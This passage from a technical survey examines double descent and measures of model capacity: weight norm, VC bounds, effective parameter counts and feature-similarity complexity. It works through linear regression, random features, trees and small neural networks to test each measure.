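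The objection is weaker against the use of double descent as a test. Jeffares and van der Schaar value such phenomena as a way to stress-test broad theories and find counterexamples. A measure proposed to explain why overparameterized networks generalize should also apply to networks trained to completion on noisy labels, so a wrong ordering there counts against it. A wrong ordering doesn't show how often the measure would mislead someone who trains carefully. The test doesn't apply to a measure meant only for well-tuned networks, but its proponents then have to state that restriction.

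The double-descent curve matters in practice for diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise from them. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained networks with between 29,000 and 240 million parameters on up to 8,192 pictures of faces. Training pairs each picture with many noise patterns, about 2,000 in common setups. In the paper's solvable model, the peak appears when the number of parameters is proportional to the number of pictures times the number of noise patterns, which is far beyond practical sizes. But test loss starts to rise much earlier, when the number of parameters is comparable to the number of pictures. Without regularization, practical models are on that rising stretch, where they begin to reproduce their training images. Beyond the peak, the loss falls again but levels off above its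 first minimum. Early stopping removed both the peak and the plateau, and the large networks then did best. A measure that predicts lower test loss from size alone would therefore be wrong about unregularized models of practical size.

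## Weight norm in place of parameter count in solvable models

Weight norm, unlike parameter count, can fall as a network widens. The idea of using it to measure capacity is older than double descent. Liu (2025), in *Be aware of model capacity when talking about generalization in machine learning*, credits the idea to Bartlett, who argued in 1998 that the size of a network's weights matters more than the size of the network. Nobody has exact formulas for the weights and test error of a trained deep network, but they exist for linear regression, where one can check how closely weight norm follows test error.

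### Least squares on both sides of the threshold

Suppose each of $n$ training examples pairs a vector $x$ of $d$ independent standard normal features with a number $y = \langle \beta_*, x\rangle + \varepsilon$. The true coefficients $\beta_*$ have squared length $r^2$, the signal strength, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Features like these are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in all directions. Let $X$ be the $n \times d$ matrix of training inputs and $y$ the vector of their outputs. With fewer features than examples, a single weight vector minimizes the squared training error. With more features than examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and the minimum-norm solution is the shortest of them:

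$$\hat\beta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y \;\;\;(d<n), \qquad\qquad \hat\beta = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}y \;\;\;(d>n).$$

Gradient descent started from zero weights also reaches the minimum-norm solution. Each step adds a linear combination of training inputs to the weights, and the minimum-norm solution is the only exact fit that is such a combination.

The excess error $R = \mathbb{E}\|\hat\beta - \beta_*\|^2$ is the expected squared test error minus the noise variance $\sigma^2$, which no predictor can remove. The expected squared norm of the fitted weights is $N = \mathbb{E}\|\hat\beta\|^2$.

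For $d > n$, replacing $y$ by $X\beta_* + \varepsilon$ gives

$$\hat\beta = P\beta_* + X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}\varepsilon, \qquad P = X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}X.$$

The matrix $P$ projects onto the $n$ directions that the training inputs span. These directions are random, so the projection keeps on average a share $n/d$ of the squared length of $\beta_*$. With $\gamma = d/n$, the part it keeps adds $r^2/\gamma$ to the norm, and the part it loses adds $r^2(1-1/\gamma)$ to the error. The noise term adds the same amount to both, $\sigma^2 n/(d-n-1)$, which is close to $\sigma^2/(\gamma-1)$ when $n$ is large. For $d < n$ the fit loses none of the signal, and the noise adds about $\sigma^2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ to both quantities. In the limit of large $n$ and $d$, therefore:

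$$\gamma<1:\quad R = \frac{\sigma^2\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \qquad N = r^2 + \frac{\sigma^2\gamma}{1-\gamma};$$

$$\gamma>1:\quad R = r^2\Big(1-\frac1\gamma\Big) + \frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1}, \qquad N = \frac{r^2}{\gamma} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1}.$$

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, analysed this estimator and recovered double descent from it, both for linear features and for features from a random one-layer network. Liu gives a formula that links $R$ directly to $N$ for isotropic features, and eliminating $\gamma$ from the expressions above reproduces it. Below the threshold $R = N - r^2$, and above it

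$$R = \sqrt{\big[N-(r^2-\sigma^2)\big]^2 + 4r^2\sigma^2}\; - \sigma^2.$$

For $r^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ the values are:

| $\gamma = d/n$ | Excess error $R$ | Squared norm $N$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| 1.1 | 2.59 | 3.41 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.13 |

As $d$ increases, the error grows without limit near $d = n$, falls to its lowest overparameterized value, 0.75, at $d = 2n$, and then rises slowly towards 1, the error of a model that always predicts zero. The curve has no first descent because even the smallest model in the sweep contains every feature that affects $y$. The error depends on $d$ and $n$ only through their ratio $\gamma$, so the table also describes a fixed problem with 500 features and a training set that shrinks from 1,000 examples to 50.

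### The same fits plotted against the norm

On a plot of error against norm, the underparameterized fits form a straight line that starts at $N = 1$ with no excess error and rises at 45 degrees, going to infinity as $d$ approaches $n$. The overparameterized fits come back from infinity along a hyperbola that passes through $(0.75, 0.75)$ and ends at $N = 0$ with an error of 1. The largest errors occur at the largest norms, so the peak is no longer in the middle of the plot. The hyperbola is U-shaped, with its minimum at $N = r^2 - \sigma^2$.

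Removing the hump is weak evidence for the norm, because any quantity that becomes infinite where the error does would also remove it, including the error itself. The norm should be judged by how well it orders models by error, and here it does barely better than the number of features $d$. Of the ten pairs among the five fits in the table, the norm orders seven correctly and $d$ orders six.

Unlike the number of features $d$, the norm responds to noise. At $\gamma = 1.1$, removing the noise lowers the error from 2.59 to 0.09 and the squared norm from 3.41 to 0.91. Both fall by 2.50 because fitted noise adds equally to $R$ and $N$. Above the threshold, the signal in the fitted weights and the signal missing from them add up to $r^2$, so each unit of signal that the model learns raises the squared norm by one and lowers the error by one. A small norm can therefore mean that the model has fitted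 little noise or that it has learned little signal. At $\gamma = 10$, the norm is small because the model has learned little signal.

Tuned regularization makes this weakness plain. For ridge regression with the penalty $\lambda\|\beta\|^2$, the best strength in this setting is $\lambda = d\sigma^2/r^2$. Liu states that the relation between error and norm then becomes

$$R = r^2 - N.$$

The reason is that this estimator is the average of all coefficient vectors consistent with the data, weighted by their probability under a normal prior, and the error of such an average is uncorrelated with the average. At the five ratios in the table, the tuned fits have excess errors of 0.18, 0.35, 0.43, 0.64 and 0.92, with no peak. Their squared norms fall from 0.82 to 0.08, so in all ten pairs the fit with the smaller norm has the larger error.

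Test error looks more classical when only the penalty varies and the numbers of features and examples stay fixed. A stronger penalty then always gives a smaller norm. In the random-feature experiments in *The φ Curve* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), test error was a U-shaped function of the norm, both with fewer features than examples and with more, on artificial data and on 300 handwritten digits. A model underfits when its norm is too small and overfits when its norm is too large, as in the textbook account of model size.

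### Random features and deterministic equivalents

Varying $d$ in the worked example changes the function that the model has to learn along with the size of the model. Random-feature regression avoids this. Its predictor is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{p} a_i\, \varphi(x, w_i),$$

where the $w_i$ are the random first-layer weights and training sets only the output weights $a_i$. The number of features $p$ can grow while the target stays the same. According to *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (2024), the model has become a popular stand-in for two-layer networks in the lazy regime, in which training barely changes the first layer.

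Wang and colleagues worked out how the squared norm of the output weights relates to the excess error, using deterministic equivalents. A deterministic equivalent is a fixed formula that a random quantity approaches as the sample grows, much as an average of many dice rolls approaches 3.5. For ridge regression the basic replacement is

$$\mathrm{Tr}\big(X^\top X (X^\top X+\lambda)^{-1}\big) \approx \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma(\Sigma+\lambda_*)^{-1}\big), \qquad n - \frac{\lambda}{\lambda_*} = \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma(\Sigma+\lambda_*)^{-1}\big).$$

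The left side contains the random training matrix $X$, while the right side contains only $\Sigma$, the covariance of the features. The second equation determines $\lambda_*$, an effective penalty that accounts for the limited sample size.

In the worked example, $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix. When $d > n$ and $\lambda$ goes to zero, the second equation becomes $n = d/(1+\lambda_*)$, so $\lambda_* = \gamma - 1$. The minimum-norm solution has no explicit penalty, but on average it shrinks the true coefficients as much as a penalty of $\gamma - 1$ would with unlimited data. Just above the threshold, at $\gamma = 1.1$, this effective penalty is only 0.1 and the noise term $\sigma^2/\lambda_*$ is 2.5. At $\gamma = 10$, the effective penalty is 9 and the noise term is 0.03, but the true coefficients are shrunk to a tenth of their size on average.

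For well-behaved data, the replacement formulas have a relative error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ with high probability. For random features, Wang and colleagues proved a finite-sample guarantee of this kind for the part of the norm due to noise. Their result for the part due to the signal holds in the limit of large samples.

Above the threshold, with no penalty, they find a straight line:

$$R = \lambda_n N + \text{constant}.$$

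The slope $\lambda_n$ depends on the number of examples and on the data but not on $p$. Adding random features beyond $p = n$ lowers both the norm and the error, so the second descent follows this line towards smaller norms. Below the threshold, the error first falls as features are added and the norm grows, then rises towards infinity as $p$ approaches $n$. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a phase transition between two branches, without double descent.

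They prefer the norm to degrees of freedom, a count of parameters that discounts directions in which the data hardly vary, because the count leaves out the target function. They do not call the norm the best measure of capacity. In the worked example, the count equals $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma(\Sigma+\lambda_*)^{-1})$, which is $n$ for every unpenalized fit with more features than examples, so it is the same at $\gamma = 1.1$ and $\gamma = 10$.

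### Comparing models of equal norm

An underparameterized and an overparameterized model can have the same norm but different errors, so the plot of error against norm has two branches. Wang and colleagues conclude that the overparameterized model has the lower error. Their proof covers random-feature regression without a penalty, where the eigenvalues that measure feature strength in successive directions fall as a power law $k^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$. Near $p = n$, the two branches are then parallel lines with slope proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, and the overparameterized line has the smaller intercept.

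The worked example gives the opposite result. The underparameterized fit at $\gamma = 0.5$ has a squared norm of 1.25 and an excess error of 0.25. The overparameterized fit at $\gamma \approx 1.45$ has the same norm but an excess error of 0.87. The hyperbola for overparameterized fits lies above the straight line for underparameterized fits at every norm they share, though the gap shrinks towards zero as the norm grows.

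In the random-features comparison, both models learn the same target from the same number of examples, but in the worked example, with 500 features, the better fit has 1,000 examples and the worse one about 346. The smaller model also contains every relevant feature, an advantage small models usually lack, whereas a few random features can only approximate their target. Wang and colleagues' result therefore applies to adding random features to a fixed problem, not to every pair of linear models with the same norm.

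Even with random features, whether the overparameterized branch lies below the other depends on the data. In experiments with Gaussian inputs and 300 training examples, it lay below for four kinds of activation function, with or without a penalty. With 300 Fashion-MNIST images, it also lay below when the penalty was substantial. Without a penalty, it started higher and crossed below the other branch only as $p$ increased, so the curve looked like the Greek letter φ. Wang and colleagues suggest that the images violate their assumptions because the pixel values are not Gaussian.

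### A scaling law in data and norm

Liu writes the usual scaling law for language models as a sum, in which one term falls with the amount of data, another falls with model size, and a constant remains. Replacing model size by the norm gives a product instead:

$$R = C\, n^{-a} N^{b}.$$

The exponent $b$ can be positive or negative. To derive this law, Wang and colleagues let the number of features grow as $p = n^q$ and the penalty shrink or grow as another power of $n$. Both the error and the norm then become powers of $n$, and eliminating $q$ leaves a relation between the two. For instance, with a weak penalty and a moderate number of features below the threshold, $R \sim n^{-(1-q)}$ and $N \sim n^{(\alpha+1)q-1}$. Solving the second for $n^q$ and inserting it in the first gives

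$$R \sim n^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}\, N^{1/(\alpha+1)}.$$

With fewer features, the error comes mainly from what the model can't represent, and the law changes to $R \sim N^{-2s/(1-2s)}$, where $s$, between 0 and ½, measures how smooth the target is. Wang and colleagues used $\alpha = 1.5$ and $s = 0.4$ in an experiment. With these values, doubling the norm at a fixed sample size divides the error by 16 when there are few features but multiplies it by 1.3 when there are more. For 10,000 examples, the law changes at about 66 features, ignoring constants. An exponent fitted to small models would therefore have the wrong sign for larger ones.

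The slope of the learning curve depends on how the norm changes with $n$ as well as on the exponent $a$. When $p$ is larger than $n$ and the penalty is so weak that the model fits the noise, the law is $R \sim n^{-\alpha}N$, but the norm grows as $n^{\alpha}$, so the error stays constant as $n$ increases. The norm either grew with the sample size or stayed level in every regime that Wang and colleagues studied, and the norms of deep networks can also grow with data. A measure built from the norm has to be divided by the right power of $n$ before it can match a learning curve.

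### VC bounds with the norm as capacity

Lee and Cherkassky (2022), in *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent*, go further than Wang and colleagues and argue that classical theory explains both descents, provided that one estimates the VC dimension correctly. They study linear classifiers on $p$ random features. If all training inputs lie inside a sphere of radius 1, they estimate the VC dimension $h$ with the bound

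$$h \le \min\big(\|w\|^2,\, p\big) + 1,$$

where $w$ is the weight vector. For a classifier without training errors, their formula for the test error is

$$\text{test error} \le \frac{3h}{n}\Big(\ln\frac{n}{h}+1\Big).$$

Below the threshold, $h$ rises with $p$, which gives the classical U-shaped curve. Above it, training selects a solution with small weights, so $h$ depends on $\|w\|^2$ rather than $p$ and falls as the model grows. With 800 training examples, the formula gives about 0.35 at $h = 20$ and becomes vacuous once $h$ is a little above 80.

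To test this, Lee and Cherkassky trained classifiers to distinguish the handwritten digits 5 and 8, using 800 training images and 2,000 test images. Least-squares classifiers reached zero training error at about 800 features, the number of training images. Support vector machines reached it at about 100 features, the number of support vectors (the training examples that determine the boundary between the classes). Beyond these thresholds, the squared norm fell, and the computed bound fell with the test error. With corrupted labels, the norms were larger, the second descent was flatter, and the overparameterized models did worse than the best small ones.

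The norm of the fitted weights rises with label noise, and Lee and Cherkassky conclude from this that the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues does not rule out VC theory. They also object that critics use bounds of order $\sqrt{h/n}$ when VC theory offers bounds of order $h/n$ for small training errors. If $h/n = 0.1$, these are roughly 32 and 10 per cent. The norm argument succeeds for classes limited by norm, but Zhang and colleagues were criticizing capacity computed from the architecture alone, and their conclusion about that still holds.

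The fit between bound and error also depends partly on the choice of constants. The worst-case theorem has a 4 where the formula above has a 3, and a 2 inside the logarithm where the formula has a 1. Lee and Cherkassky recommend the smaller values because the worst-case values make the bound too loose for real data. With the smaller constants, the formula is an empirical model of test error, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the error lies below it.

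The condition on the inputs is a more serious difficulty. Lee and Cherkassky rescale each feature to lie between −1 and 1 in order to place the training inputs in a sphere of radius 1. That does not follow, since a vector of 10,000 such features can have a length of up to 100. The general form of the bound multiplies $\|w\|^2$ by the squared radius of the sphere, and the correction can change the answer completely. In the worked example, inputs have a squared length of about $d$, so the corrected capacity per training example is

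$$\frac{d\,N}{n} = \gamma N = r^2 + \frac{\sigma^2\gamma}{\gamma-1} \qquad (\gamma>1).$$

The ratio of norm-based capacity to the number of examples is 3.75 at $\gamma = 1.1$, 1.5 at $\gamma = 2$ and 1.28 at $\gamma = 10$. It never drops below $r^2 + \sigma^2 = 1.25$, so the capacity always exceeds the number of examples and guarantees nothing. The ratio also keeps falling after $\gamma = 2$, where the error starts to rise again.

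More generally, *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020) proves that any bound of a type common in learning theory must sometimes be very loose for the minimum-norm linear fit. Such a bound therefore can't account for every case in which the minimum-norm fit predicts well. The norm may still follow the error in particular experiments, such as the one with digits, because the theorem concerns the size of the bound.

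### From fixed features to trained networks

In linear regression the squared norm is the natural choice, but a deep network offers many norms. The closest counterpart of $N$ is the sum of all squared weights. Liu cites the study by Jiang and colleagues, in which this sum's rank correlation with the generalization gap is only 0.073, far below the path norm's. The evidence from regression therefore supports a kind of measure that, in its most direct form, barely predicted the ranking of trained convolutional networks. Lee and Cherkassky acknowledge a similar obstacle, since nobody has an analytic estimate of the VC dimension for many methods, including deep learning.

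Models with fixed features also leave out feature learning, which changes how much a limit on the norm can achieve. Liu describes a result with Dadi and Cevher about functions that a two-layer network can represent with a small path norm. To learn such a function to within an error $\epsilon$ in $d$ dimensions, kernel methods, whose features are fixed in advance, need on the order of $\epsilon^{-d}$ examples. Two-layer networks need on the order of $\epsilon^{-(2d+2)/(d+2)}$, which is always less than $\epsilon^{-2}$. For $d = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants and factors that depend on $d$, that is ten billion examples against about 70. But finding the best network in this class is computationally hard in general, so the result does not ensure that ordinary training will reach it.

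Experiments with trained networks also suggest that the norm is only part of the explanation. In a paper accepted at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, researchers at LMU Munich studied training at the edge of stability, where the sharpness of the loss stays near the highest value that the step size allows. They found that the tendencies towards small weights and towards flat minima conflict in this regime. Neither a small norm nor low sharpness was enough to explain good generalization, and the best networks balanced the two.

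## Effective parameters and whether the second descent depends on the axis

A double-descent curve has the number of parameters on its horizontal axis, which treats all added parameters as the same kind. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, checked how Belkin and colleagues had added parameters in their experiments on decision trees, boosted trees and random features. In all three, the second descent begins exactly where Belkin and colleagues switched to a second way of adding parameters. Curth and colleagues conclude that these curves do not contradict the classical U-shaped curve, and they limit the claim to methods other than deep learning.

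### Leaves first, then trees

A regression tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, by testing one feature at a time. For a new input, it predicts the average label of the training examples in the same leaf. Belkin and colleagues trained trees on 10,000 handwritten digits and counted leaves as parameters. A single tree can't have more leaves than training examples, and it stops splitting earlier if every leaf contains only one label. To raise the count further, they grew more full-sized trees and averaged the predictions. The trees differ because each split considers only a random selection of pixels.

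The curve therefore consists of two sweeps drawn end to end:

1. With one tree, adding leaves first lowers the test error and then raises it.
2. When the tree reaches its full size, at about 2,000 leaves, the sweep switches from leaves to trees.
3. Each extra tree adds up to 2,000 leaves to the count, and averaging over more trees lowers the error again.

Curth and colleagues ran the two sweeps separately. With the number of trees fixed, test error was U-shaped or L-shaped (falling, then level) in the number of leaves. With the number of leaves fixed, it was L-shaped in the number of trees. Switching from adding leaves to adding trees at a smaller tree size moved the peak or removed it. Averaging more small trees lowered the error a second time even though small trees never fit the training set perfectly, so the second descent in this experiment does not depend on interpolation.

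The same is true of gradient boosting, which trains small trees in sequence, each on the errors that the previous ones left. Belkin and colleagues used trees with ten leaves, added rounds until the squared training error was close to zero, and then averaged several separately boosted models. Test error was U- or L-shaped in the number of rounds and L-shaped in the number of models.

Comesaña Cimadevila (2025), in *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning*, repeated both experiments on genomic data. The task was to predict whether tuberculosis bacteria resist the drug isoniazid, using 250 resistant and 250 susceptible isolates. When the number of leaves grew first and then the number of trees, the squared test error fell from 0.135 to 0.115, rose to between 0.135 and 0.145, and ended at about 0.10 with 50 trees. With a single tree, the error fell from 0.137 at 2 leaves to 0.107 at 20,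 then rose to 0.194 at 500. With 100 leaves per tree, the error fell from 0.136 for one tree to 0.097 for 50.

The shapes match those on the digits, but the numbers may be unreliable. A single tree with 500 leaves has an error of 0.145 in one sweep and 0.194 in the other, although the two should be the same model. The feature matrix has 765,413 rows and 4 columns, or roughly 1,531 rows per isolate, so each row seems to describe one genetic variant. If the data were split 70:30 into training and test sets by row, variants from the same isolate would be in both sets. Comesaña Cimadevila also used one fixed random seed.

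For trees and boosting, the argument that the second descent depends on the axis is hard to dispute. Adding trees to a forest is different from growing a larger tree, and plotting both on one axis is a choice.

### Minimum-norm regression as a model of fixed size

The random-feature experiment is harder to split up, because Belkin and colleagues increased only the number of features. Curth and colleagues found the switch in the minimum-norm solution. They proved that when there are more features than examples, minimum-norm least squares makes exactly the same predictions as ordinary least squares on $n$ new features. These are an input's coordinates along the $n$ principal directions of the training inputs, the directions in which they vary most.

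The proof takes a few lines. The singular value decomposition writes the training matrix as $X = U\Sigma V^\top$, where the columns of $V$ are the $n$ directions and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ records how strongly the data extend along each. A training input's new coordinates are then a row of $B = XV = U\Sigma$, and a new input $x$ becomes $b = V^\top x$. Inserting the decomposition into the minimum-norm formula gives

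$$x^\top X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}y \;=\; x^\top V\, B^\top (BB^\top)^{-1} y \;=\; b^\top B^{-1}y,$$

and $B^{-1}y$ is the ordinary least-squares solution for the square matrix $B$.

Minimum-norm linear regression on one training example with features $(3, 4)$ and label 10 gives the weights $(1.2, 1.6)$. The single principal direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the example's coordinate along it is 5, so ordinary regression on that coordinate gives one weight, 2. For a new input $(1, 0)$, the first model predicts 1.2 and the second predicts $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$. The predictions match because the two-parameter model has also fitted only one number.

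Up to $n$ features, each new feature therefore adds a number for regression to fit. Beyond $n$, regression always fits $n$ numbers, and extra features only change the directions. Curth and colleagues varied the number of directions and the number of surplus features separately by keeping only some of the principal directions, which is called principal component regression. Test error was U-shaped in the number of directions kept and L-shaped in the number of surplus features. By switching more than once which of the two they increased, they could produce several peaks, including some well beyond $n$ features.

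They also took measurements to find out why surplus features help. Label errors have the greatest effect along directions in which the training inputs barely vary, because fitting the errors there takes large weights. Adding surplus features increased the variation along the weakest directions, so the same errors did less damage.

This decomposition shows less than the one for trees, because nobody chose to switch methods at $n$ features. Anyone who keeps adding features and uses the minimum-norm solution has only one axis to move along, and it passes through the peak. To move the peak, Curth and colleagues had to change the method by discarding directions that the minimum-norm solution keeps.

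### How many parameters a prediction uses

Finding a separate decomposition for every method is laborious, so Curth and colleagues looked for a single count that covers them all. Their starting point is that all three methods are smoothers. A smoother predicts a weighted sum of the training labels,

$$\hat f(x_0) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x_0)\, y_i,$$

where the weights $s_i(x_0)$ depend on the input $x_0$. In a tree, each training example in the same leaf as $x_0$ gets an equal share and the others get zero. If the labels contain independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and the weights don't depend on the labels, the noise in the prediction has variance $\sigma^2\|s(x_0)\|^2$, where $\|s(x_0)\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Spreading the weight over many examples makes this sum small.

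The generalized effective number of parameters on a set $I_0$ of inputs is

$$p^0 = \frac{n}{|I_0|}\sum_{j\in I_0}\|s(x_j)\|^2 .$$

For ordinary linear regression with fewer features than examples, evaluated on the training inputs, the effective parameter count equals the number of features. A $k$-nearest-neighbour predictor averages the labels of the $k$ closest training examples. Its $k$ nonzero weights are each $1/k$, and their squares add up to $1/k$, so the count is $n/k$ for $n$ training examples. With 10,000 examples, there are 10,000 effective parameters for one neighbour, 1,000 for ten, and 1 for a model that always predicts the overall average.

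The same arithmetic shows why adding trees lowers the effective parameter count. Suppose each tree has a single training example in the leaf where a new image lands. One tree gives that example a weight of 1, for a count of $n$. If the image lands with a different example in each of twenty trees, each example gets a weight of 1/20, and the count falls to $n/20$ even though the forest has twenty times as many leaves.

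The effective parameter count depends on which inputs one uses to compute it. A linear smoother that fits any set of training labels perfectly must reproduce each training input's label from that label alone, so its count on the training inputs is always $n$. On new inputs, the weights, and so the count, can differ between perfect fits. Curth and colleagues proved a related result, that a second descent among perfectly fitting models is impossible when the test inputs are the training inputs with freshly drawn labels. All such models make identical predictions on those inputs, so they have the same error. Much of classical statistics measured error this way, which may be one reason statisticians did not notice double descent earlier.

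When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective parameter count on new inputs, the curves for trees, boosting and random features became U-shaped. The count rose during the first sweep of each experiment and fell during the second, so the models from the second descent appeared to the left of those at the peak, with lower errors.

The worked regression example of the previous section, with isotropic features, shows the folding in formulas. For large $n$, the count on new inputs is $nd/(n-d)$ with $d<n$ features and $n^2/(d-n)$ with $d>n$. Writing $q$ for the count divided by $n$, the excess error is

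$$R=\sigma^2 q \;\;(d<n), \qquad R = \frac{r^2}{1+q}+\sigma^2 q\;\;(d>n).$$

The second expression is the classic U-shaped curve, because as $q$ rises the model misses less of the signal but fits more noise. However, the two branches don't coincide. With 1,000 examples, models with 500 and 2,000 features both have a count of 1,000, but their excess errors are 0.25 and 0.75, respectively.

A U shape also means that the effective parameter count does not rank models by test error. A higher count goes with lower error to the left of the minimum and higher error to the right. The folded curve supports the count as a description of complexity in the classical sense, but does not show that it can predict which of two models has lower test error.

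### Extension to neural networks

A neural network's prediction is not obviously a weighted sum of training labels. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, showed how to write it approximately as one. Each training step changes the weights $\theta$ by a small amount $\Delta\theta_t$, and the change in the output is close to the gradient times that amount. Adding up all steps gives

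$$f_T(x)\approx f_0(x)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta f_{t-1}(x)^\top\Delta\theta_t .$$

With squared loss and a single output, each $\Delta\theta_t$ is a linear combination of the differences between the labels and the current predictions. Working backwards through the steps, we can therefore write the final prediction as a weighted sum of the labels plus a term from the random starting network. These weights determine the effective number of parameters.

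Jeffares and colleagues tested the approximation on a small network that distinguishes the digits 3 and 5. For small learning rates, its error was negligible and orders of magnitude smaller than that of the usual linear approximation around the starting weights. The approximation requires the gradient for every training and test example at every step, which is probably too much computation for very large networks.

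They then trained networks with one hidden layer to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 photographs. As they increased the width, test error showed double descent. The effective parameter count on training images rose throughout, while the count on test images fell beyond the interpolation threshold. They also studied grokking, where test error keeps improving long after the network fits its training set. Some researchers attribute grokking to shrinking weights, but others have produced it while the weight norm was growing. Jeffares and colleagues replicated an experiment of each kind, and in both the two counts diverged as test error improved. The weight norm alone would be misleading in the experiment where it grew.

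*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* gives a similar account using effective dimensionality, which roughly counts the directions in weight space that the data determine. Effective dimensionality rises until the network fits its training set, then falls along with the test error. Curth and colleagues object that in linear regression without a penalty, it stays at $n$ once there are more features than examples, so it can't explain the second descent there.

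### The objection that the count contains the test error

Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, published in May 2026, argue that the count removes double descent by construction because it is implicitly a form of test error. They prove this for a special case. If the training and test labels are pure noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the smoother's weights do not depend on the labels, the expected test error is

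$$\sigma^2\Big(1+\frac{p^{\text{test}}}{n}\Big),$$

where $p^{\text{test}}$ is the count on the test inputs. The 1 comes from the noise in the test label and the rest from the noise in the prediction. A plot of error against the count is then a straight line, whatever the model.

When the data contain a signal, the identity covers only part of the error. In the formulas for $R$ above, $\sigma^2 q$ is the contribution of fitted noise, and the count leaves out the error from missed signal. Two models with equal counts can therefore have different errors, as the fits with 500 and 2,000 features do. The identity also requires weights that don't depend on the training labels, which rules out decision trees, boosted trees and trained networks. Allerbo and Schön therefore overstate the point when they say that these measures can never show double descent. They are right that for linear models a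 fall in the count is the same as a fall in the noise part of the error, so plotting one against the other adds little evidence.

### Feature-similarity complexity

Allerbo and Schön propose a measure that ignores predictions altogether. They look at the features $\varphi(x)$ that a model computes from an input. If all inputs have the same features, the model can only produce a constant. If the features of different inputs are perpendicular, its prediction at one input places no restriction on its prediction at another. Feature-similarity complexity is one minus the average squared cosine of the angle between the feature vectors of two random inputs:

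$$\mathrm{FC}=1-\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\left[\left(\frac{\varphi(x)^\top\varphi(x')}{\|\varphi(x)\|\,\|\varphi(x')\|}\right)^{2}\right].$$

The inputs 0 and 1 are enough to illustrate the measure. A straight-line model with features $(1, x)$ maps them to $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The angle between these vectors is 45 degrees, so the squared cosine is 1/2 and the complexity is 0.5. A quadratic model with features $(1, \sqrt2\,x, x^2)$ maps the same inputs to $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,\sqrt2,1)$, so the squared cosine is 1/4 and the complexity is 0.75. Allerbo and Schön prove that the measure always rises with the degree of a polynomial kernel. It also rises with every split of a decision tree.

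For a network, the features change during training. Allerbo and Schön use the gradient of the output with respect to the weights as the feature vector, and average the complexity over training steps, giving more weight to steps that reduced the training loss more. They then repeated experiments by Belkin and colleagues and added one on boosting:

| Model and data | What grows | Second descent against feature-similarity complexity |
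|---|---|---|
| Random features, digits | Number of features | Yes |
| Random forest, digits | Leaves, then trees | Yes |
| Network with one hidden layer, digits | Hidden units | No |
| Network with one hidden layer, cats and dogs | Hidden units | No |
| Gradient boosting, cats and dogs | Depth of the trees | No |

The results for random forests contradict those of Curth and colleagues because adding trees moves the two measures in opposite directions. Suppose two inputs share a leaf in one tree but not in another. The squared cosine is 1 in the first tree and 0 in the second, so the average complexity of a single tree is 0.5. Averaging the two trees gives a cosine of 1/2, a squared cosine of 1/4 and a complexity of 0.75. A forest is more complex by this measure because it can distinguish inputs that one tree treats as identical. It also spreads its predictions over more training examples,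 which lowers its effective number of parameters. Neither paper disputes the test errors.

In the network experiment on digits, Belkin and colleagues passed trained weights from one network to the next only up to the interpolation threshold, and started larger networks from random weights. Allerbo and Schön copied this scheme with 1,000 digits, where the switch falls at 10,000 parameters, and the second descent began exactly there. The large networks started from random weights had lower feature-similarity complexity than the networks started from trained weights. As in the tree experiment, one axis joins two training procedures, and Allerbo and Schön suggest that the double descent in this case may be an artefact of the change in procedure.

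The explanation doesn't apply to networks in general, since the peak Belkin and colleagues saw did not depend on inherited weights. Allerbo and Schön randomly initialized all their cat-and-dog networks and also found a peak as they varied the number of hidden units.

Feature-similarity complexity needs no test labels, so the absence of a second descent for the networks is a real finding, although it rests on small networks and on measurements with 20 training images at a time. As a measure of generalization, feature-similarity complexity has the same serious weakness as parameter count. For models with fixed features, it does not depend on the labels, the penalty or the number of training examples. Its value is the same for true and random labels, and for 100 examples and 10,000, so it can't locate a peak that moves with the sample size or match a learning curve. Allerbo and Schön intend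 this, since they want to describe what a model could learn rather than what it did learn.

### When a measure absorbs the test error

Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, define complexity through test error openly. They use ordinary least squares as a ruler. With $d$ Gaussian features, a correct linear model and noise variance $\sigma^2$, its expected generalization gap is

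$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{d}{n}+\frac{d}{n-d-1}\Big),$$

which rises steadily with $d$. The degrees of freedom of any other model are the value of $d$ at which least squares would have the same gap. With 1,000 examples, for instance, a forest with a gap of $1.5\sigma^2$ has about 500 degrees of freedom.

Patil and colleagues state that their estimate of degrees of freedom presumes an estimate of prediction error. When a model has no training error, the gap between test and training error equals the test error, so on any one problem the degrees of freedom are the test error converted to another scale. Plotting test error against them for perfectly fitting models must therefore give a rising curve. Patil and colleagues call this version emergent. Their intrinsic version excludes the signal by training and testing the same procedure on pure noise. For linear models that fit perfectly, the gap is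 then $\sigma^2(1+p^{\text{test}}/n)$, so the intrinsic value depends only on $p^{\text{test}}$, the count of Curth and colleagues.

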